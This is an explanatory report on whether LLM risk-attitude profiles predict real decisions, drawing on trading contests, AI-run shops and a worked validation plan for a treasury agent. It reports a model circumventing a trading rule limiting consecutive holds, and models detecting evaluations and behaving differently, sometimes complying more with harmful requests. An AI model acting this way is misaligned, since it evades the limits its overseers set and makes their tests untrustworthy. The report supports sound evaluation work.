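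These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the experiments that found transfer had the model give much the same kind of response twice. In the drone, triage and investment tasks, the model rates a danger and picks a course of action. In all the games by Abels and colleagues, it gives a number from 0 to 10, plays with a scripted partner and faces the same kinds of outcome. A model that ranks one cause above another and then recommends the higher-ranked one to a donor makes nearly the same judgement both times.

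Elicited preferences mostly failed to transfer when they had to affect something other than a choice, such as the quality of an essay or the accuracy of an answer. They also failed to transfer after much smaller changes, such as when Yamin and colleagues printed a probability in the prompt. A model can therefore behave differently in tasks that look alike to a person. There is a similar hint in studies of people, where the lottery that best predicted health behaviour was about medical treatments and was given to doctors.

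If this explanation is right, lottery results should best predict a model's behaviour at work when it must also choose between two options with stated odds. A fund's risk committee might give a model such a choice. But a model that runs the portfolio by itself can lose money through poor research before it faces a choice like this.

Positive and negative findings can also both be true because some concern the order of models and others concern the size of an effect. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the stakes from $10 to $10 million, the premiums of Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol all grew, but the models' order was the same at both stakes. A rank correlation would therefore suggest a perfectly stable attitude. A fund could have used the small gambles to choose the least cautious of the four models, but if it had also used them to budget for the large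 gambles, it would have underestimated how much expected value each model would give up.

The same difficulty arises when a developer trains a model to have a particular attitude to risk. Suppose the training uses gambles of about $100 and the model learns to require a 10% premium. The developer can't assume the same premium at $10 million, because untrained models require a larger premium as the stakes rise, and training on small gambles might leave that increase in place. The training might also change the model's behaviour only for small sums. Testing the model on more $100 gambles would not reveal either problem.

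## Records of models making decisions with real consequences

The models' choices in those experiments had no real stakes. Since 2025, companies have also given models real money to trade with and real shops to run. The models don't keep the money, but the organisers can lose it. These trials show how much a model bets when it can choose the amount, and whether it keeps to its own plan as prices change. But a loss can result from bad luck, poor skill or the organisers' instructions, as well as from a willingness to take risks.

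### Trading with $10,000

The best-known trading trial is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, which lasted just over two weeks and ended on 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and the state of its account. It could bet on a rise or a fall in any of six cryptocurrencies, hold a position or close it. It also chose each position's size and leverage, which is how many dollars of exposure it took for each dollar it put up. At a leverage of 20, a 5% move against a position wipes out the deposit behind it. The models had no way to request human approval.

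The table combines final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* with the trading styles Nof1 observed in test runs and early in the season.

| Model | Final balance | Trading style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | largest positions, one or two at a time; highest stated confidence |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | wide limits on losses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | one or two positions; rarely bet on a fall |
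| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | most trades; smaller positions; often bet on a fall |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | fewest trades; wide limits on losses |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | smaller positions; lowest stated confidence |

Together, the models lost about 30% of the money. GPT-5 lost the most, but Qwen's positions were often several times as large as GPT-5's, so losses alone are a poor measure of how much risk each model took.

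Position size is an ambiguous measure of risk too. Qwen also set the tightest stop-losses, the prices at which a losing position closes automatically. A larger position with a tighter stop-loss can put less money at risk. For example, a $60,000 position that closes after a 1% fall risks $600, while a $20,000 position that closes after a 5% fall risks $1,000. Betting on all six cryptocurrencies to rise can provide little more diversification than betting on one, because their prices tend to move together.

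Nof1 then moved to American technology stocks. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, eight models entered four contests over two weeks, with $10,000 for each contest. They lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.20 made money in every contest, which accounts for four of the six. Under the same prompt, Grok made 158 trades in one contest and Qwen made 1,418.

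Some of the models' trading habits seem to have carried over from the first season. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that Claude mostly bet on prices rising, Gemini readily bet on them falling, and Qwen readily used high leverage. This suggests that models from the same developer may have a lasting trading style, although it is only one person's summary.

### What one trade implies

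Nof1 published one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades in detail. On 19 October 2025, with $10,259 in its account, the model bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000, with 20x leverage. The plan was to sell if the price fell to $106,361, for a loss of about $1,032, or rose to $111,000, for a gain of about $1,844. The model's stated confidence was 0.72. It kept to this plan for almost 16 hours, through 443 evaluations, until the price reached the $111,000 target.

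The trade resembles a two-outcome lottery, except that nobody stated the odds. Because the model chose the size of the bet, we can calculate which CRRA coefficient would make that size the best one. At the best size, a slightly larger bet would add as much expected utility from the gain as it would take away through the loss. If p is the chance of reaching the target first, and we ignore fees and the model's one other position,

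p × 1,844 × 12,103^(−g) = (1 − p) × 1,032 × 9,227^(−g),

where 12,103 and 9,227 are the account values in dollars after a gain and a loss. The coefficient depends heavily on p:

| Chance of reaching the target first | Implied CRRA coefficient |
|---|---|
| 36% | about 0 |
| 42% | about 1 |
| 72% | about 5.6 |

On Holt and Laury's scale, the model's implied risk aversion ranges from "risk neutral" to "stay in bed", the most risk-averse category, depending on the bet's assumed chance of success. If bitcoin's price moves in no predictable direction, that chance is 36% and the average profit is zero, so a risk-averse trader would refuse the bet. If the model really had a 72% chance, risking only a tenth of the account was very cautious.

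The stated confidence doesn't show which row applies. Nof1 found that models' confidence scores seemed unrelated to their trading results, so 0.72 may not be an estimate of the odds. Nof1 also influenced the size of the bet. In early tests, models had made many small trades and lost their gains to fees, so Nof1 introduced leverage, encouraged fewer and larger positions, and tied position size to confidence. A large position could therefore show that a model was following instructions.

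### Two agents with the same loss

Suppose two agents each have $10,000 and make the same bet, which will either gain $4,400 or lose $4,000. The true odds are even. Both agents lose, and their account statements are identical.

Agent A had the correct odds. It accepted an even chance of losing 40% of its money for an average gain of only $200, so its CRRA coefficient must be below about 0.22. Agent B misread the market and estimated its chance of winning at 80%. By that estimate, the average gain was $2,720. An agent with any coefficient up to about 3.3 would have taken that bet, so Agent B might be far more cautious than Agent A.

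A cap on position size would restrain both agents, but only Agent B misjudged the odds. If Agent B were told the true odds, it would refuse the bet unless its coefficient was also below 0.22. Telling Agent A the odds wouldn't change its decision. A lottery with stated odds might show that Agent B is cautious, but it wouldn't show the misjudgement that cost $4,000.

Models made errors like Agent B's while Nof1 was preparing the first season. Several read a list of prices in the wrong order, even when the prompt explained it, and so misjudged the state of the market. A model that makes this mistake can bet heavily on a price rise that has already ended.

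Identical agents can also get different results by luck. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, compared identical trading set-ups whose schedules differed by 15 minutes. In one pair, the first set-up lost $88 and the second made $21. They also replayed recorded market situations three times and required the model to trade. Two Qwen models changed the asset or the direction of the bet in about 90–95% of situations, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 35%. A single season of trading shows only one of the many results the same agent could have produced, and Nof1 saw its own rankings change from run to run.

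### How settings determine the risk

Barton and colleagues studied two much larger groups of trading agents. In the first, agents traded 12 highly speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026, using real money that users had put into 3,505 accounts. The median account kept about 49% of its value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, so frequent trading was expensive regardless of the agent's attitude to risk.

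All of these accounts used the same Qwen model, but users could give written instructions and set sliders for risk tolerance, trade size and other habits. Differences between accounts therefore can't show that one model is bolder than another. Within one hour, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same cryptocurrency, which shows a risk that a test of a single agent would miss. If a pension fund divided its money among many copies of one model, the copies might all make the same mistake at once.

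The second group traded mostly with simulated money at live prices from June to August 2026. Each step up the five-point risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4. When users named a leverage in their instructions, the agents generally followed it. The median leverage was 5 in both calm and turbulent markets. Prices in the most turbulent sixth of cases varied 5.7 times as much as in the calmest sixth. In standard portfolio theory, an investor with the same CRRA coefficient and expected return in both markets would use about 1/32 as much leverage in the turbulent one, because the best leverage is inversely proportional to the square of volatility.

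An exchange liquidates a position, or closes it, when losses have used up most of its deposit. The share of positions that were liquidated rose from 0.7% in the calmest markets to 4.3% in the most turbulent. Agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation in 45% of the positions they opened, but they chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it.

Agents that followed recent price trends and had the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but suffered 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. These agents' losses depended far more on how users had set them up than on a general attitude to risk in the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a test in live markets for stocks and cryptocurrencies, likewise found that the software built around a model affected results more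 than the choice of model did.

In one of Nof1's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to choose "hold" no more than three times in a row. It got around the rule by using a separate planning action to interrupt the sequence, then went back to holding. Holding a position isn't necessarily dangerous, but a model that gets around a trading rule could also get around a pension fund's investment limits. A choice between two lotteries doesn't test whether a model follows such limits.

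### Shops run by a model

A shop takes risks when it buys stock that may not sell or agrees to a price before it knows the cost. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model to make a profit, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and discouraged orders much larger than the shop's machine could hold.

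A shop run by a language model lost nearly 20% of its value, according to Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*. Anthropic reports that the sharpest drop came when the model bought many metal cubes to sell for less than they cost. The model had quoted prices without researching them, so the loss need not reflect a reckless bet on demand. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Both cautious and bold shopkeepers would have taken that offer, so the model's attitude to risk doesn't explain why it didn't.

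The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer Claude models and better tools, and the shop's finances improved. The shopkeeper had to check with a human before making purchases. A second Claude agent acted as chief executive and decided whether to grant requests to treat customers leniently. It refused more than 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Asking for approval is not good evidence of caution when the approver agrees this often. Anthropic suspects that many of the models' bad decisions came from their training to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

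The shop also nearly took a gamble that neither agent recognised as one. An employee proposed fixing the price of onions for purchase in January, and the chief executive drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose, so a doubling would have cost it $260. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures. A model running a shop has to notice a gamble that a tester would point out in a lottery.

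Andon Labs later gave models larger budgets. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to spend less than $100,000. The company itself had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent totals $270,000, so humans made the largest financial commitment.

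The store lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely. If Luna relied on that forecast when spending, it could have made the same mistake as Agent B.

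The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini, opened the same month with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee suggested that the agent had forgotten earlier orders because they no longer fitted in the text it could process at once. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

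### Comparison with lottery profiles

Nof1's report on its first season, the study by Barton and colleagues, and Anthropic's accounts of Project Vend do not compare the models' decisions with lottery or questionnaire profiles, so they provide no evidence about whether those profiles predict real decisions.

Some of the same models appear in tests of risk-taking. Ge and colleagues gave lotteries to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the study of simulated drone, triage and investment tasks included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. Both studies date from 2026, after Alpha Arena's first season had ended, so neither provided a risk profile before the season began. Comparing their results with the final balances now would not be a fair test of prediction, because the prompts and tools were different and, with one season per model, a match could easily be a coincidence.

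## What validation would justify relying on a profile

A hypothetical manufacturer has $12 million in cash. It wants a language model with access to its bank account and accounting software to decide each day how much cash to keep on hand and where to put the rest. The supplier describes the model as risk-neutral because the model valued a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens at 9.5 tokens. The manufacturer has to decide whether the model may move money, how much, and with whose approval.

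### From a score to a decision

The score supports that decision only if four claims hold. Earlier experiments contain a failure of each.

| Claim | Test | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is repeatable | Repeat the question, reword it and reorder the options | Claude Opus 5's valuation changed by 1.46 tokens when it saw all the rungs together |
| Instruments agree | Give the same model a ladder, a list and a questionnaire | One small model looked bolder than another on a questionnaire but more cautious in lotteries |
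| The score predicts behaviour in the target task | Compare it with the agent's decisions about cash | The costs that GPT-5 stated, in its minimal setting, fitted only 24% of its diagnoses |
| The prediction holds at the target stakes | Repeat the comparison with millions of dollars | Claude Sonnet 5's premium rose from 10% at $10 to 24% at $10 million |

Evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose lottery scores have a correlation of 0.5 with questionnaire scores, and questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how boldly agents handle cash. The correlation between lottery scores and the handling of cash then lies within

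0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.5²)),

which is anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The boldest models in the lotteries could still be the most careful with cash, so the manufacturer needs a direct comparison.

A direct comparison can also make some of the other evidence unnecessary. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) argues that a test's validity depends on the claim someone bases on it. The paper distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Whether the agent keeps enough in the account for Friday's wages is a criterion, while an "attitude to risk" is a construct. If lottery scores reliably predicted decisions about wages, the manufacturer could use the scores without knowing what they measure or whether questionnaire results agree with them. The supplier does need that agreement if it wants to claim that the model is risk-neutral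 in general.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the same framework but leaves out comparison with an accepted standard, because none exists for what it studies. The manufacturer is better placed because it can use years of bank statements to work out which decisions would have left it short of cash.

Published benchmarks seldom include such a comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. One of the paper's examples also applies to token gambles. A mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result doesn't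 predict how a model handles awkward ones. Token gambles use easy numbers too, such as half of 20, while a real decision may involve figures that are harder to calculate, such as next month's cash flow.

There is even less guidance on testing agents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines recommendations from 52 studies but leaves out agents, and says that practices for testing them have only recently begun to develop. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that evaluations of agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them.

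### Pricing the decisions and the errors

The manufacturer should first list the decisions it wants to delegate and what each kind of error would cost. Suppose it has $1 million that it may not need for 30 days. In a deposit at 4% a year, the money would earn about $3,300. If a large customer pays late, however, the company will need the money early and have to take an emergency loan, for a net loss of $50,000. If p is the chance of late payment, the deposit is worth making on average when

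(1 − p) × 3,300 > p × 50,000,

which means when p is below about 6.2%.

A risk coefficient hardly matters here. Someone with a CRRA coefficient of 2 who judges the outcome by the company's total cash would also make the deposit whenever p is below about 6.2%, because $50,000 is small compared with $12 million. The quality of the decision depends mainly on how well the agent predicts late payment, which a lottery with stated odds doesn't test.

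Attitude to risk matters more for rare, large losses. Suppose a fund would pay $60,000 a year more than government bills on a $10 million investment, but has a 1-in-500 chance of losing all of it. On average, the fund would earn about $40,000 more than the bills. If choosers judge outcomes by the company's total cash, one with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would find the fund attractive, but one with a coefficient of 2 would not. Both would look risk-neutral on a $20 gamble, because $20 is tiny compared with the company's cash.

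The agent should also be able to ask for help. Suppose a phone call that costs $100 in staff time would tell the treasurer for certain whether the customer will pay late. If the chance of late payment is 5%, making the deposit without calling is worth $635 on average, while calling first is worth $3,035. Calling is the best choice whenever the chance is between 0.2% and 97%, so a test that offers only "deposit" and "don't deposit" would measure a choice the agent should rarely make alone. But if the agent asks about everything, the treasurer may start approving requests without reading them, so the test should also count unnecessary questions.

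### Testing the agent that will do the job

The manufacturer should test the complete agent, with the prompt, tools, spending limits and model version it plans to use. In trading trials, agents built on the same model took very different risks depending on their users' settings, and a profile of the model alone would not show those differences.

The manufacturer can build most of the test from past invoices, bank balances and payment dates. The agent must estimate the odds from these records, as it would at work. Real records will contain few disasters, so the manufacturer should add constructed cases, such as a fund whose prospectus mentions a risk of total loss on page 40. The model may also have seen relevant material in training, a problem Bean and colleagues warn about in benchmarks generally. If a bank in the records later collapsed, a model that had read the news could avoid it without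 assessing any risk. Changing the names and dates helps, but records from after the model's training are safer.

For each case, the tester should record the agent's estimate of the risk as well as its decision. If the agent declines the deposit when the true chance of late payment is 3%, it gives up about $1,700 on average. An agent that put the chance at 10% needs better forecasts, while one that correctly put it at 3% needs clearer instructions about how much caution the company wants. The tester should ask for the estimate in a separate conversation, because models in the study of diagnoses made different decisions when the prompt included a probability. That estimate may still differ from the one the agent used to make its decision.

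A tester also needs more than one estimate per case. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Qwen3-Max's danger ratings for the same drone flight conditions had a standard deviation of about half their mean. If a model's ratings vary that much, the tester would have to average many of them before concluding anything about its attitude to risk.

The tester should count refusals separately and record what happens to the money after each one. A standing instruction may, for example, keep the money in the risky fund for another year.

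### Predictions and baselines

Before the test, the manufacturer should write down what the profile predicts, including the formula that turns a score in tokens into decisions about dollars. Otherwise a tester could claim that the profile predicted either result, citing its caution about large sums if the agent is cautious or its neutral score on the ladder if the agent is bold. The plan should also specify the test cases, how refusals will be treated and what result would count as success.

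The plan should also cover exclusions. In the study of drone, triage and investment tasks, the models ranked in the same order on all three tasks only when Grok 4 was left out. When it was included, the correlation between the drone task and each of the other two had a p-value of 0.47. The agreement among the other five models is strong enough to remain convincing even though a model was dropped afterwards, but a weaker result might not be.

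A profile also has to predict better than simple rules that need no profile. The most obvious rule assumes that the agent always maximises expected value. Others assume that it behaves like its previous version, or like the average of several other models. A "risk-neutral" profile makes the same predictions as the expected-value rule, so it can't improve on it. A profile can improve on that rule only if the model departs from maximising expected value and the profile predicts where.

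Suppose the profile correctly predicts 150 of 200 decisions and the expected-value rule 140, a difference of five percentage points. Only the decisions on which their predictions disagree help show which is better. If they disagree on 30, the profile must be right on 20 of these and the rule on 10. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold. A split of 21 to 9 would meet it, because one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

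The size of the errors matters too. The profile might give better predictions for 20 small deposits but a worse one for the $10 million fund, so the manufacturer should also compare the dollar cost of acting on each set of predictions.

### How many models and how many runs

A supplier might instead try to show that lottery scores predict behaviour across models. With nine models, as in the main panel of Mikaelson and colleagues, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. At 0.67, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.92, so the scores might predict behaviour very well or hardly at all.

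A small study can also miss a useful relationship. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of nine models has just over a one-in-four chance of finding a significant result. An 80% chance would require about 29 models, or about 85 if the true correlation is 0.3. Models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so 29 models may provide less evidence than 29 independent ones.

Validating a profile against behaviour is even harder when models have similar scores. Salaudeen and colleagues list a restricted range of scores as a threat to this kind of validation. In the token game, four of the nine models had almost the same certainty equivalent, which leaves very little variation to correlate with behaviour.

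Testing each model on more scenarios measures its behaviour more precisely, so measurement error does less to weaken the observed relationship between profiles and behaviour, but the comparison still includes only nine models. Many scenarios are more useful for testing whether a profile predicts when one particular agent will take risks. The manufacturer cares most about this question and can study it with a single agent and several hundred varied cases.

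Rare failures take far more runs to rule out. Suppose the agent completes 300 independent runs without once leaving the company unable to pay wages. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The manufacturer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the agent made one such decision on each of 250 working days a year, a 1% failure rate would mean a 92% chance of at least one failure that year.

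| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in 250 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 22% |
| 75,000 | 0.004% | 1% |

The runs must also be independent and resemble the agent's real work. Ten repeats of each of 30 scenarios make 300 runs, but if the agent does the same thing every time in a given scenario, the manufacturer has only 30 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 9.5%. This is a particular problem with newer models, which are easy to profile because they behave consistently, since that consistency also makes repeated runs less informative about other situations.

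The manufacturer can save some effort by scoring decisions instead of outcomes. An agent that puts $10 million into the fund with a 1-in-500 chance of total loss will usually have a good year, and the loss might not show up in the balance for centuries. Anyone who reads the agent's orders can see the exposure on the first day.

### When the agent recognises a test

All of these calculations assume that the agent behaves in the test as it will at work, but language models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 746 tests and real conversations and asked them where each came from. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored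 highest within each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues report that an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for work by agents.

These results only show what models can do when asked, but other evidence suggests that models can also think about tests unprompted and change their behaviour in response. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem found that reasoning models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect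 a test, for example by complying more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake.

An agent that handles cash might take more risk in a test than in real use because nobody can lose money, or less because it expects someone to check. Lotteries are probably among the easier tests to spot. Li and colleagues identified tests partly by asking whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world, and a wrong answer about imaginary tokens would not.

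Models can also misclassify real work as a test. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the models that Needham and colleagues studied labelled interactions as tests too often. If an agent takes more risk when it treats the money as imaginary, misclassifying real work could cost the manufacturer money.

Building tests from real conversations only partly solves the problem of models recognising them as tests. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that models rated conversations originally written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, even after the model under test had rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend using real conversations from the same model family and reporting how recognisable a test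 is alongside its results.

A better option is for the manufacturer to run the agent alongside its treasurer. The agent would prepare orders from each day's real invoices and balances, and the software would record the orders without sending them to the bank. This removes most of the clues that a test is artificial. But the account would reflect the treasurer's decisions, so the agent would never face the consequences of its own. A live trial with a small sum would expose the agent to those consequences. Some models become more cautious as the stakes rise, though, so a successful trial with $50,000 would not establish how the agent would handle $10 million.

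### After an update

A validation result applies to the version that the manufacturer tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes whether a result is correct from whether it extends to other versions of an AI system. For example, a company that updated from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 would have no usable profile of the newer model from the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues, because that model refused too many questions.

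A change to the prompt, the tools or a safety filter can matter as much as a new model. After each change, the manufacturer could rerun a fixed set of cases and repeat the full validation if the results differ. Small sets will miss important changes. If an agent used to make a certain kind of error in 10% of cases and now makes it in 20%, the manufacturer needs about 200 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The manufacturer should also keep some cases secret so that the supplier can't tune the agent to pass them.

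### Whether a cheap profile is enough

Few companies can afford tens of thousands of realistic runs, especially with many models to compare, but a token ladder needs only 550 short answers. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a model's average risk aversion can be a good first step for a company looking for a particular kind of model. It seems unreasonable to demand proof of predictive validity before a company uses that average to make a shortlist.

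Shortlisting is a modest use of lottery scores, but it helps only if the scores are related to how models handle cash, which researchers have yet to establish. Suppose the manufacturer picks three of nine models by their lottery scores and tests only those. If the scores are unrelated to how models handle cash, it has a two-in-three chance of discarding the best model, the same as if it had chosen three at random. The manufacturer could instead test each model on 20 of its own past decisions, which need not cost much more than the ladder and would test the actual job. Lottery scores are worth using for a shortlist only if they work better than that alternative.

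A quick profile can still help a tester decide what to test, even if the lottery score itself predicts nothing. If reordering the options changes a model's answers about tokens, the tester should also reorder the funds in the cash task. If the model's premium grows with the stakes, the tester should include large sums.

The greater danger is that a score makes a buyer careless. A manufacturer that reads that a model is "risk-neutral" might stop requiring a second signature. Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and Salaudeen and colleagues similarly warn that benchmarks which don't capture the real risk could create a false sense of security.

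Limits on the agent's authority can replace much of the evidence. If the bank gives the agent access to only $500,000, the agent can't lose the other $11.5 million, and the manufacturer doesn't need 75,000 runs to show that this money is safe. The bank's software should enforce the limit, because the agent may not follow an instruction in the prompt. In one of Nof1's trading tests, a model found a way around a rule about how often it could hold its position.

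How much evidence the manufacturer needs therefore depends on what it wants to do with the profile.

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Describe how a model answered | Repeated and reworded questions, with the gamble, prompt, version and refusal rate |
| Choose models for further testing | Scores that predicted behaviour in similar tasks better than a few sample decisions did |
| Let the agent advise the treasurer | Tests of its estimates and recommendations on the company's own cases |
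| Let the agent move money within a limit | Tests of the complete agent with sums up to that limit, followed by a live trial |
| Let the agent move large sums alone | Independent tests at full stakes, including rare losses, with a failure rate low enough for the number of decisions |

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide, before looking at the evidence, how much risk it will accept, demand stronger evidence where an error would do more harm, and publish its decision and reasons. The manufacturer could decide in advance that no single error may cost more than $500,000. If the agent then performs well on ordinary deposits but the tests of rare losses are inconclusive, the manufacturer could let it make deposits up to that limit and leave the choice of funds to the treasurer.
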